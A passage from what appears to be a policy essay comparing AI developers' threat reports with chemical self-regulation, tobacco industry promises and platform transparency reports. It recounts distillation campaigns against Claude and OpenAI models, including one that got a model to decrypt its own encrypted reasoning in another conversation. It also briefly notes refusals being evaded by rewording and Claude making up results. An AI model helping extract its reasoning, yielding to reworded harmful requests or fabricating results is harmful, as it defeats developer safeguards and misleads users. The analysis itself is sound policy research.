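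Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, which OpenAI's memo had singled out, thus accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported.

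Anthropic said it identified Moonshot by matching technical data attached to some requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and MiniMax by comparing the timing of its requests with its product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Just Security, a law and policy journal, considers OpenAI's disclosure to the House Select Committee on China corroboration. Anthropic and OpenAI hold separate records, which makes a shared mistake less likely, but they have the same commercial interest in the conclusion.

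Anthropic then argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Critics cite good Chinese models as proof that the controls don't work. Anthropic replied that these models depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American ones, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, so restricting chips would limit both original training and copying.

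The argument is weakest on how much the copying depends on chips. A Chinese developer can collect Claude's answers without advanced chips of its own, because Claude runs on other computers. It does need chips to train a model on those answers, but Anthropic also wrote that distillation takes a fraction of the time and cost of independent development. If so, a limit on chips hampers copying less than it hampers independent development, and could make copying more attractive. Blocking fraudulent accounts might do more to stop copying.

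Anthropic's count of exchanges also can't show how much the Chinese models benefited. Measuring that would require comparing models trained with and without the copied answers, or at least estimating the difference from the Chinese companies' training data. Chip restrictions may still be good policy for other reasons, but the 16 million exchanges are much better evidence that copying took place than that the restrictions would prevent it.

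Both companies also present distillation as a safety problem. Anthropic argued that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using the originals to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems. It added that releasing the copies openly multiplies the risk. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, discusses both safety and national security. A regulator could test part of the safety claim independently by downloading the open Chinese models and checking which harmful requests they refuse.

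The American government has backed the companies' accusations. ASIS International describes a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused China of a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese developers in a joint advisory and judged that the Chinese government probably knew what they were doing. The agencies have intelligence sources that AI developers lack, but they may also have relied on the developers' records, so their support may be only partly independent. eSecurity Planet reported that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

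Three weeks later, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had tried to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models, the internal working that users don't normally see. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to decrypt it in another. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and that the number of users had reached 15,000 by the time the company fully stopped the operation on 28 July.

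OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's statement. OpenAI told him that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". That may well be true, since explaining how it recognised Moonshot's accounts could help Moonshot hide the next ones. But readers had less information for judging this claim than they'd had for Anthropic's accusation in February.

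By November, some commentators wanted the government to go further. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and called on the government to add Chinese developers implicated in distillation to the Entity List, which would restrict American exports to them.

### How well each motive fits

OpenAI's reports look more like an attempt to prevent regulation than Anthropic's do. They describe propaganda that few people saw and hackers who used AI only to speed up old methods, which suggests that existing safeguards are working. But OpenAI also asked Congress for help with distillation, and both companies have kept publishing since California and New York passed their reporting laws. A company that published only to prevent such laws would have had less reason to continue, although it might still fear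 stricter ones. Anthropic's GTG-1002 report led a senator to call for tougher regulation, which makes it hard to explain as an attempt to prevent regulation.

OpenAI's references to its own policy proposals are direct evidence that it wants to shape rules. They appeared one month after the Blueprint and three months after the submission on the Action Plan, which fits that aim. But OpenAI had already been publishing threat reports for a year and would probably have published the ones containing these references anyway. The references are therefore better evidence of why it wrote those introductions than of why it investigated the cases.

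The distillation disclosures best fit the wish to burden rivals. In them, developers accuse competitors by name, and Anthropic used its own to support restrictions that would slow those competitors down. Johnson notes that Moonshot's Kimi is one of several Chinese models that offer good enough performance at little or no cost, so the American companies could lose customers to them. LeCun's charge also fits Anthropic's post on distillation better than the GTG-1002 report that provoked it, because Anthropic did warn about open models in the post. But even there, it asked for limits on chips and a coordinated response to distillation, not a ban on open models.

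Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, a market it gave up for what it describes as national security reasons. The revenue it lost is a costly signal that its worries about China are sincere. Its support for tighter controls on China is a weaker signal, because they would cost it few sales there. Anthropic could still sincerely believe in the controls even if they also hurt its competitors.

Good faith explains several details that the other motives don't. Anthropic reported that Claude had made up results, which was awkward for a company that sells Claude to businesses. It also published the GTG-1002 case within two months of detecting it. OpenAI fixed the flaw behind the July distillation campaign. It believed other companies' models had the same flaw, so it shared what it knew with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A company that cared only about beating its rivals would have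 been tempted to let them find the flaw themselves.

Other details fit good faith less well. The GTG-1002 report gave defenders no indicators of compromise, and OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot without showing why. Security could justify both decisions, but a company that wanted attention without scrutiny would have made the same ones. Anthropic also did not use either the GTG-1002 report or the distillation post to ask for outside checks on how well it detects misuse. Such a request would have been stronger evidence of good faith than a call for threat sharing or export controls, because it would have exposed Anthropic itself to scrutiny.

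## Chemicals: voluntary codes beside mandatory emissions data

Outsiders can't measure how well AI developers control misuse, so they can't test whether the companies that publish threat reports control it better than those that don't. When the American chemical industry's trade association started a voluntary programme called Responsible Care in 1989, the law already required plants to report their toxic emissions. Economists could therefore run that kind of test by comparing what companies promised with what their plants released.

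### What members promised

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so even careful companies had a reason to want careless ones to improve.

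Responsible Care began in Canada in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association made it a condition of membership. The association's members, about 180 companies that made most of the industry's output, agreed to ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, such as planning for emergencies and checking how customers handled chemicals.

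The codes required companies to have certain procedures but not to achieve particular results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox pointed out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year, a company assessed its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

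The association later tightened the programme, as Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. It added a voluntary peer review in 1996, and in 2002 it announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification started in 2005, and all members had to complete it by the end of 2007. The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and tracking environmental goals, but they did not require any particular level of emissions. The association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

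By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988. If the industry hoped the programme would preempt regulation, it didn't succeed for long, although nobody knows how strict the law would have become without it.

### Why anyone could test it

Two years after Bhopal, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory. A manufacturing plant with at least ten full-time employees must report its releases each year if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical, or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must make the reports public. In 2006, 22,880 facilities reported 4.25 billion pounds of disposal and other releases, according to EPA's *2006 TRI Public Data Release*.

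The law also applied to companies outside the association, which gave researchers a comparison group. The data start in 1987, so they also show what plants released before Responsible Care began. Because each plant reported each chemical separately, researchers could compare plants of the same size that made similar products.

### Members and non-members

King and Lenox used the inventory to follow about 1,500 companies with 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

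Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to be members. Members also improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the decade, so a member could truthfully have reported large reductions while falling behind non-members.

But the comparison is hard to interpret because companies chose whether to join. The programme would look worse than it was if companies that found pollution hardest to cut joined to improve their image, and better if the companies that joined were going to cut pollution anyway. King and Lenox tried to deal with this by comparing each company with itself before and after it joined, and the difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. This method relies only on companies that joined or left during the study, and there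 were few of these, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. The result is weak evidence that the programme did harm and doesn't suggest that it helped.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for plants whose companies had joined Responsible Care for reasons unrelated to those plants. Suppose local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey makes joining more attractive to Dow Chemical. Dow's plant in Louisiana then enters the programme too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If plants like that one get cleaner relative to similar plants outside the programme, the programme is probably the cause. The method fails if Dow develops a cleaner process for New Jersey and also uses it in Louisiana, because the Louisiana plant would then have improved even if Dow had never joined.

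An early draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* found in a simple comparison that members' plants emitted about 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than non-members' plants. Correcting for companies' choice to join reduced the gap to between 3% and 5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so most of the original gap came from which companies had joined. The final version, published in 2013 and based on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so this increase amounts to roughly four years of lost progress. Its size is uncertain because the estimate changed so much between versions, but neither version found that members had cut pollution more than similar non-members.

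The industry replied, in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with directly helping to improve the programme. King is not a neutral judge of his own influence, but public evidence of poor results plausibly made outside certification harder to resist.

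In the finished version of their study, however, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average. They followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. To avoid crediting certification with a decline that other plants shared, they compared the change in members' emissions after certification became mandatory with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. They also corrected for companies' choice to join, much as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did.

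The 2013 draft found some signs of larger reductions in 2009 and 2010, so certification may have worked slowly. But a recession was also changing how much plants produced in those years. Members may have improved in ways that emissions data don't measure, such as emergency planning. The most likely explanation for the pollution result is that auditors certified management systems, and a company can have a good system for tracking modest goals.

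### How accurate the inventory is

The inventory is independent of Responsible Care but not of the companies, because plants report their own releases. Many of the figures are estimates. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describe plants estimating a release by subtracting the amount of a chemical in their products from the amount they bought. A small error in either amount can cause a large error in the estimate. If a plant buys 1,000,000 pounds and believes 990,000 went into its products, it will report a release of 10,000. If only 985,000 went into its products, it released 15,000, so an error of about 0.5% in one figure left a third of the release unreported.

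De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA's monitors measured. Large drops in reported emissions did not always match similar drops at the monitors. De Marchi and Hamilton also checked the first digits of the reported figures against Benford's law, a pattern in many sets of naturally occurring numbers in which about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. People who make up or guess numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, didn't follow it, which suggests that plants were not estimating those emissions accurately.

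According to *TRI Data Quality*, EPA staff look for errors by calling plants that report the largest releases or the largest changes from the year before. These calls should catch a misplaced decimal point, but a plant that understates its releases by the same proportion every year is less likely to get a call.

These problems cast more doubt on the fall of nearly 50% in the industry's emissions than on the comparison between members and non-members. If every plant understates its releases by a fifth, the total is wrong, but members' releases relative to non-members' are still correct. The comparison is distorted only if the two groups make different errors. King and Lenox acknowledged that members might have reported more carefully than non-members, which would have made members look dirtier.

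### Dangers that no list includes

The inventory covers only chemicals that the government has already listed, so it can't alert anyone to a new danger. Section 8(e) of a separate law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, is supposed to do that. It requires a company to "immediately inform" EPA if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, Congress was responding to concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, as with vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers. EPA has received more than 20,000 section 8(e) reports since 1977.

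By 1991, EPA believed companies were withholding a lot of information. Some had found serious effects, such as tumours in laboratory animals, but had weighed them against other evidence and decided they didn't need to report them. EPA held that a company should report such a finding before weighing it against other evidence. OpenAI had a similar problem before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, when the people who held the information also decided whether it was serious enough to pass on.

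EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) offered companies a partial amnesty. A company that searched its files and submitted studies it should have reported earlier would pay $15,000 for each one involving effects on people and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. A company would reach that cap with 67 human studies or 167 of the other kind and pay nothing for any more, so those with the most unreported studies had the strongest reason to submit them all.

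The amnesty drew so many records that EPA had to allow extensions for companies with large volumes to review. Several companies paid the full $1 million (EPA, 2005), which means each had at least 67 studies that it should already have reported. By then, EPA had been receiving reports under section 8(e) for 14 years, and it could not have told from them how many were missing.

DuPont took part in the amnesty but did not report everything. Since 1951 it had used PFOA, a chemical that persists in the human body, to make Teflon-related products at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. By 1987 it knew that tap water in nearby homes contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline allowed. EPA learned of both findings in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained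 the documents while suing DuPont for local residents.

EPA brought a case against DuPont in 2004, and the company settled in December 2005. It paid $10.25 million, the largest administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained, and committed another $6.25 million to environmental projects. The theoretical maximum for the placenta study alone was $183.8 million, because the law allowed a fine for each day over nearly 20 years. EPA settled for less partly because a judge might have counted only the last five years. DuPont was also ready to argue that the study merely confirmed what it had already reported about animals.

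The amnesty weakened the part of the case about drinking water. EPA had issued so many notices and amendments while running the amnesty that the judge couldn't tell whether the agency had waived its right to penalise DuPont. However, enforcement seemed to encourage other companies to report, as EPA noted a significant increase in reports from industry after it filed the case.

### No inventory of AI misuse

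Threat reports are more like section 8(e) notices than like the inventory. Both describe something notable that a company found, without showing how much it left out. But regulators could compare chemical companies' claims with the inventory, and no independent data series on AI misuse yet allows the same comparison for threat reports.

King and Lenox wrote that in many industries an investigation like theirs "would be almost impossible". To repeat it for AI, researchers would need figures on misuse from developers that publish threat reports and from those that don't. The figures would have to use the same definitions and start before the first reports in 2024. Researchers would also need something like the toxicity weights, to compare a thousand romance scams with one attempt to make a biological weapon. Anthropic's totals of banned accounts can't be used for such a study, because they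 measure the company's enforcement rather than misuse.

Even with such figures, the comparison would be harder than it was for chemicals, because people who misuse AI try to avoid being caught. Suppose one developer joins a voluntary programme and drives out 1,000 scammers, of whom 600 move to a developer that hasn't joined. A study that compared the two developers, as Vidovic and colleagues compared certified plants with others, would add the rise of 600 at the second to the fall of 1,000 at the first. It would credit the programme with a reduction of 1,600, although the real reduction is 400.

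A chemical plant can also estimate its releases from its purchases and products, without monitoring the chimney. A developer knows how much people use its model in total, but it can't subtract the legitimate use to find the misuse, because it would first have to tell the two apart. Publishing a plant's emissions also doesn't make the next year's emissions harder to detect, so a chemical company could not have justified secrecy as a developer can, by the need to protect its detection methods.

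The incentives also differ. Cutting pollution usually cost a chemical company money, and most of the benefit went to its neighbours. An AI developer loses money when someone distils its model or runs up bills on stolen API keys, so it has good reason to stop such misuse even without a code or law. Propaganda and romance scams cost the developer much less, because the victims are other people. Responsible Care's record is a better guide to what voluntary promises are likely to achieve against that kind of misuse.

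## Tobacco: promises and research used to delay regulation

American chemical plants had to report their emissions, so economists could check the industry's promises within about ten years. Tobacco companies had no similar duty in 1954, when they promised to help find out whether smoking caused disease. In 2006, a federal court ruled that they had deceived the public about the link for half a century.

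### The Frank Statement

Cigarette sales had risen for 20 years when Americans suddenly began to smoke less. Pontius (1966), in *Decision and Aftermath*, reported that consumption in July 1953 was 11% lower than a year earlier. Medical research linking smoking to cancer had frightened people, and the companies' advertising added to the fear because brands competed to seem the least harmful, which kept reminding smokers that cigarettes might be harmful.

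The presidents of five cigarette companies met that year and hired a public relations firm. They agreed that no company would suggest its cigarettes were less risky than the others', according to the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), an appeal ruling in the government's later case against the industry.

A pact like this can prevent unravelling, because if every seller agrees to keep quiet about safety, none will be the first to disclose. The cigarette companies did not fully keep the pact. The National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001) describes advertisements from the 1950s that presented filters as a technological answer to the health scare. But a company could sell filters without admitting that smoke caused cancer.

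On 4 January 1954, the companies and several growers' and warehouse associations published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. *TIRC Announced* reproduces the text. The sponsors said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee, with a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity" in charge and advisers who had no stake in cigarettes.

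Some of the companies' scientists were already worried. In 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the research and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States* cites the trial court's finding that the companies had by then documented many known carcinogens in smoke. But a carcinogen in smoke doesn't prove that smoking causes cancer in people, and some executives may have sincerely expected researchers to clear their product. In Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies argued that their pledges were not false when they made them, which is easier to defend than their other claim, that they had kept them.

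### What the committee studied

According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the companies' public relations adviser, John Hill, persuaded them that supporting science was better than shunning it. By funding research, they could amplify the scientists who doubted the link between tobacco and disease.

The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, could do this without falsifying results. Its first scientific chairman, Clarence Cook Little, testified in 1960 that it had done no studies of tobacco smoke. It also didn't sponsor epidemiology, which compares disease rates in different groups of people and was the obvious way to test whether smoking was harmful. In a 1989 survey of scientists the council had funded, only one in six said their work had anything to do with understanding smoking and health. The council could fund sound research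 on other aspects of cancer, and the companies could truthfully say they were spending millions on science.

According to the Justice Department's brief, company lawyers directed some of the funded projects and designed them to produce favourable results. The companies then cited the findings without revealing that they had paid for them.

They also withheld relevant findings. Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, wrote in 1962 that much of his department's data remained unpublished because it concerned carcinogens or patentable material. In the same report, he called the evidence against smoking "overwhelming".

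Government scientists also gave the industry a say in government research. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes how the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco representatives to help plan its search for a less hazardous cigarette. The institute assumed that the companies wanted safer cigarettes and knew things about the product that it didn't. The companies did have that knowledge, but it gave them influence over which questions the government asked.

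### A code and a weak warning

In January 1964, the U.S. Surgeon General published a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Within months, nine manufacturers announced a Cigarette Advertising Code. They promised not to aim advertisements at people under 21 and to have an administrator screen health claims. In a master's thesis on cigarette advertising from 1950 to 1965, Pontius concluded that the code had "failed to effectively change the main thrust" of that advertising, but his study covered only the code's first months.

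The timing suggests that the companies wanted to prevent regulation, and documents from other countries show the motive more directly. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document written for a large British-based tobacco company as evidence that companies knew voluntary agreements were ineffective but promoted them to avoid binding rules and gain access to governments. *The tobacco industry’s thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes an industry representative there who wrote in 1995 that a voluntary code could serve "as a demonstration of responsibility with Government".

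Despite the American code, Congress passed a law, but a mild one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, had issued a rule requiring health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. Congress replaced it with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required one sentence on each pack: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The Act also barred the FTC and the states from requiring any other health statement on packs and, until mid-1969, from requiring any health statement in advertisements.

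The companies had to print a warning, but it was much weaker than what Rodgman had written privately three years earlier, and no state could strengthen it. Here a weak national law prevented stronger state laws, whereas Maxwell and colleagues modelled voluntary steps that prevent a law.

### How the public found out

Researchers published the first studies of the industry's internal documents in 1995. Two settlements in 1998, one with Minnesota and one with most of the other states, then required the companies to publish documents they had handed over in lawsuits. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute* notes that the companies have still withheld some, citing legal privilege or trade secrets.

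The US government sued tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law against organised crime that also covers repeated fraud by businesses. After a nine-month trial with almost 14,000 exhibits, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had knowingly defrauded smokers. She found that they had falsely denied that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive, had presented "light" cigarettes as less harmful, and had suppressed research.

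However, she found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. She also found that one manufacturer, Liggett, had left the conspiracy by admitting that smoking causes cancer and is addictive. Liggett sold discount cigarettes and did little conventional advertising, so it probably had less to lose from this admission than companies with famous brands.

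The appeal court upheld most of the judgment in 2009. The companies disputed how Kessler had applied the law, but told the court they weren't challenging her findings of fact. Kessler had also ordered the companies to publish corrections. The American Lung Association, which had joined the case to argue for stronger remedies, notes in *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* that the corrections didn't run until 2017 and 2018, more than 60 years after the Frank Statement.

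### A standard number that misled

The companies also published exact figures for tar and nicotine. In the 1950s, they measured these in different ways, so smokers couldn't reliably compare brands. In 1966, the FTC told manufacturers they could state the figures if they used a standard test, the Cambridge Filter Method, in which a machine takes a two-second puff of 35 millilitres every minute until the cigarette burns down to a set length.

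The FTC did not make American companies publish the results. Australian health authorities, however, began publishing tar figures in 1967, and packs carried them until 2006, according to *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*.

Anyone could repeat the machine test for tar and get much the same number, but people don't smoke like the machine. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the paper around the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. The machine puffed as before and recorded less tar. Smokers who wanted their usual nicotine took bigger or more frequent puffs, or covered the holes with their fingers.

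This invented example assumes that tar depends only on how much undiluted smoke comes through the filter.

| | Machine, ordinary cigarette | Machine, ventilated cigarette | Person, ventilated cigarette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each puff | 35 ml | 35 ml | 50 ml |
| Share of the puff that is smoke | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Number of puffs | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Total smoke | 350 ml | 175 ml | 350 ml |
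| Tar | 16 mg | 8 mg | 16 mg |

The ventilated cigarette is rated at half the tar of the ordinary one, but its smoker inhales as much tar as the machine drew from the ordinary one. Under the industry's usual cut-offs, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Trade Commission Guidance Regarding Tar and Nicotine Yields in Cigarettes* (2008), a cigarette rated at 16 mg would be called "full flavor" and one rated at 8 mg "light".

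Real smokers compensated for much of the difference in rated nicotine. *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake* compared groups of Japanese men. Going by the ratings, men whose brands were rated at 0.1 mg of nicotine should have taken in about one-eleventh as much as men whose brands averaged 1.1 mg, but their urine contained 53% as much cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. They did take in less nicotine, but the difference was much smaller than the ratings implied.

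The FTC's choice of a standard test was sensible, because most public health officials in 1966 believed that cigarettes with less tar would cause less lung cancer. But the D.C. Circuit noted that the companies knew by the late 1960s and early 1970s that low-tar cigarettes were unlikely to help, and they understood better than regulators did how smokers compensated. They kept promoting these cigarettes to people worried about their health.

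The FTC proposed changing the test in 1997. The companies wanted to keep it, while public health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader scientific review. The FTC withdrew its guidance in November 2008 (Federal Register, 2008). All four major American manufacturers objected. Philip Morris warned that companies might start using rival methods again and confuse smokers further, which was a reasonable worry, although a single method had misled smokers too.

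A more intensive machine test of cigarettes wouldn't have been enough. *Mandated lowering of toxicants in cigarette smoke* describes tests in which machines puff harder, with some or all of the filter's ventilation holes blocked. These tests record more tar and smaller differences between brands, but they still rank the brands, and smokers could take that ranking as a guide to their own risk.

The official test also gave the companies a legal defence. The Illinois Supreme Court relied partly on the FTC's guidance when it ruled that Philip Morris was not liable under state law for its "light" labels. The D.C. Circuit later rejected the argument that the FTC had approved such labels. A poor official metric for AI safety could likewise give developers a defence. For example, they could train their models to refuse a fixed list of harmful requests and cite those refusals, even if users could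 get around them by rewording the requests.

### Reports required since 2009

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 put the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in charge of regulating cigarettes. Manufacturers must give the agency the ingredients and quantities for each brand, along with information about the nicotine each product delivers. They must also report harmful constituents. In 2012, the FDA listed 93 of these, including benzene and formaldehyde, but it initially asked manufacturers to measure only about 20.

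The Act also requires companies to submit documents they produce about their products' effects on health and behaviour. If that duty had existed in 1962, Reynolds would have had to give the government the data that Rodgman described. But a company can still avoid reporting an unwelcome finding by never doing the study.

Congress told the FDA to publish the constituent figures by brand, in a form that was understandable and not misleading to ordinary people. Ten years after the Act passed, the agency had not done so. The history of the tar ratings suggests why this is difficult, since smokers might assume that a brand with half the formaldehyde is half as dangerous.

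The FDA does use constituent data to decide whether companies may sell new products, often by comparing them with older ones. It is much harder to tell whether the reports have improved anyone's health. Smoking among American adults fell from about 21% in 2009 to about 12% in 2022, but it had been falling for decades, and higher taxes, smoking bans and e-cigarettes probably contributed. The FDA had not published the figures, so few smokers can have changed brands because of them.

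### How far the comparison with AI goes

Tobacco companies denied that their product was harmful, including in the Frank Statement. AI developers differ in that they publish cases in which their products helped criminals, such as detailed accounts of hacking campaigns, and critics sometimes accuse them of exaggerating.

Like the tobacco industry's research committee, OpenAI and Anthropic choose which questions get studied. They decide what their investigators look for and which results they publish. As with the committee's grants, every published case could be sound and the most important questions, such as how much misuse the companies miss, could still go unstudied.

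Kessler could establish fraud because she could compare the companies' public statements with what their own scientists had told them. Outsiders have no comparable collection of documents from AI developers. They shouldn't assume deceit, but they can't rule it out from threat reports alone. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may reveal some internal records.

There is a good case against using tobacco as a precedent at all. Cigarettes harm people who use them as the maker intends, so protecting smokers meant selling fewer cigarettes. Most people who use a chatbot aren't committing fraud or writing malware, and a developer can ban those who are without losing much revenue, so it has less reason to deny that they exist. AI developers also compete openly over whose models are safer, which the cigarette companies had agreed not to do.

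Access to the evidence also differs. Independent scientists could study smokers without the industry's permission, so tobacco companies had to cast doubt on research that was already public. Much of the evidence about AI misuse is in the developers' own records, so rules designed to stop companies from disputing outside research would do little to get those records released.

Tobacco is also a poor guide to how often companies' promises are fraudulent, since people cite it because the fraud was so large and well documented. To estimate how common such fraud is, a regulator would also have to count the industries that kept their promises, which are much less likely to end up in court or have their internal documents published.

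## Online platforms: from voluntary transparency reports to legal duties

AI threat reports grew directly out of the reports that online platforms began publishing in the 2010s, and some of the same investigators have worked on both. Like AI developers, the platforms started reporting voluntarily while governments were deciding how to regulate them. European lawmakers later made some of this reporting compulsory, so researchers can check how the reported numbers changed.

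### Google and Facebook begin to report

In April 2010, Google launched an online tool that showed how often governments asked it for users' data or told it to remove content. Google explained in *Greater transparency around government* (2010) that "greater transparency will lead to less censorship". The first figures covered the second half of 2009, when American authorities made 3,560 requests for data (Claburn, 2010, *Google Tool Reveals Government Hunger For Data*). Google also reported how many removal requests it had refused, but not yet how often it had handed over users' data.

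Google's report gave totals, which are more useful than selected cases. But the totals mostly counted what governments did to Google, and a company has less reason to hide numbers that make someone else look bad. Consumer Watchdog, an American advocacy group, said the report was strongest on "governmental interference with Google services".

Facebook's reports also dealt with other people's conduct. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) dates the series to 2017, when the company described a covert campaign linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. In 2018, Facebook began posting about "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", its term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. Meta's list of reports has more than 20 entries for 2019, most about networks from one country or a few. The company added monthly reports in 2020, switched to quarterly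 ones in 2022 and now publishes twice a year.

OpenAI has moved the other way, from reports on several cases to reports on single operations. A regular schedule gives a company less freedom to choose when readers learn about a case, although Meta has changed its schedule several times.

Facebook still chose which cases to describe. When it extended its reports to milder kinds of deception in October 2020, its head of security policy promised "notable examples" (Gleicher, 2020, *Inauthentic Behavior Report*). The company has also published running totals of the covert networks it has disrupted since 2017, which Social Media Today quoted as 39 from Russia, 31 from Iran and 11 from China. These figures don't show that Russia runs more networks than China, because the company may be better at finding Russian ones. If it caught 60% of Russian networks and 10% of Chinese ones, for example, there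 would have been 65 Russian networks and 110 Chinese ones.

### From Meta to OpenAI

The career of Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, connects the two kinds of report. According to OpenAI, he co-founded a disinformation research lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, and later led threat intelligence at Meta. He joined OpenAI in February 2024. When he briefed national security officials in Washington that June, he found that they had printed out his report and highlighted its main findings, according to a profile in the Sun Journal.

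OpenAI's early reports resembled Meta's, which gave each network its own entry. They also used the scale for comparing influence operations that Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020).

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
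| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

Nimmo designed the scale for researchers who can see an operation's posts but don't know what its operators wanted. None of the five operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

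The scale doesn't measure how much uplift the operators got from AI. It also suits operations that want a large audience better than those that don't. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this criticism and quotes Anthropic, which asked in 2025 for "new frameworks" after finding a business that ran fake personas for paying clients. A fake consultant who spent months winning one official's trust, for example, would stay in Category 1 until the official acted. A regulator who saw only the rating might dismiss the operation too soon.

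### What Meta and X still publish

Meta still publishes threat reports, though none appeared between May and December 2025. Meta explained in August 2025 that it was changing the format. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, covers fraud, influence operations, terrorist groups and companies that sell spyware. Meta also still posts indicators of compromise for other investigators.

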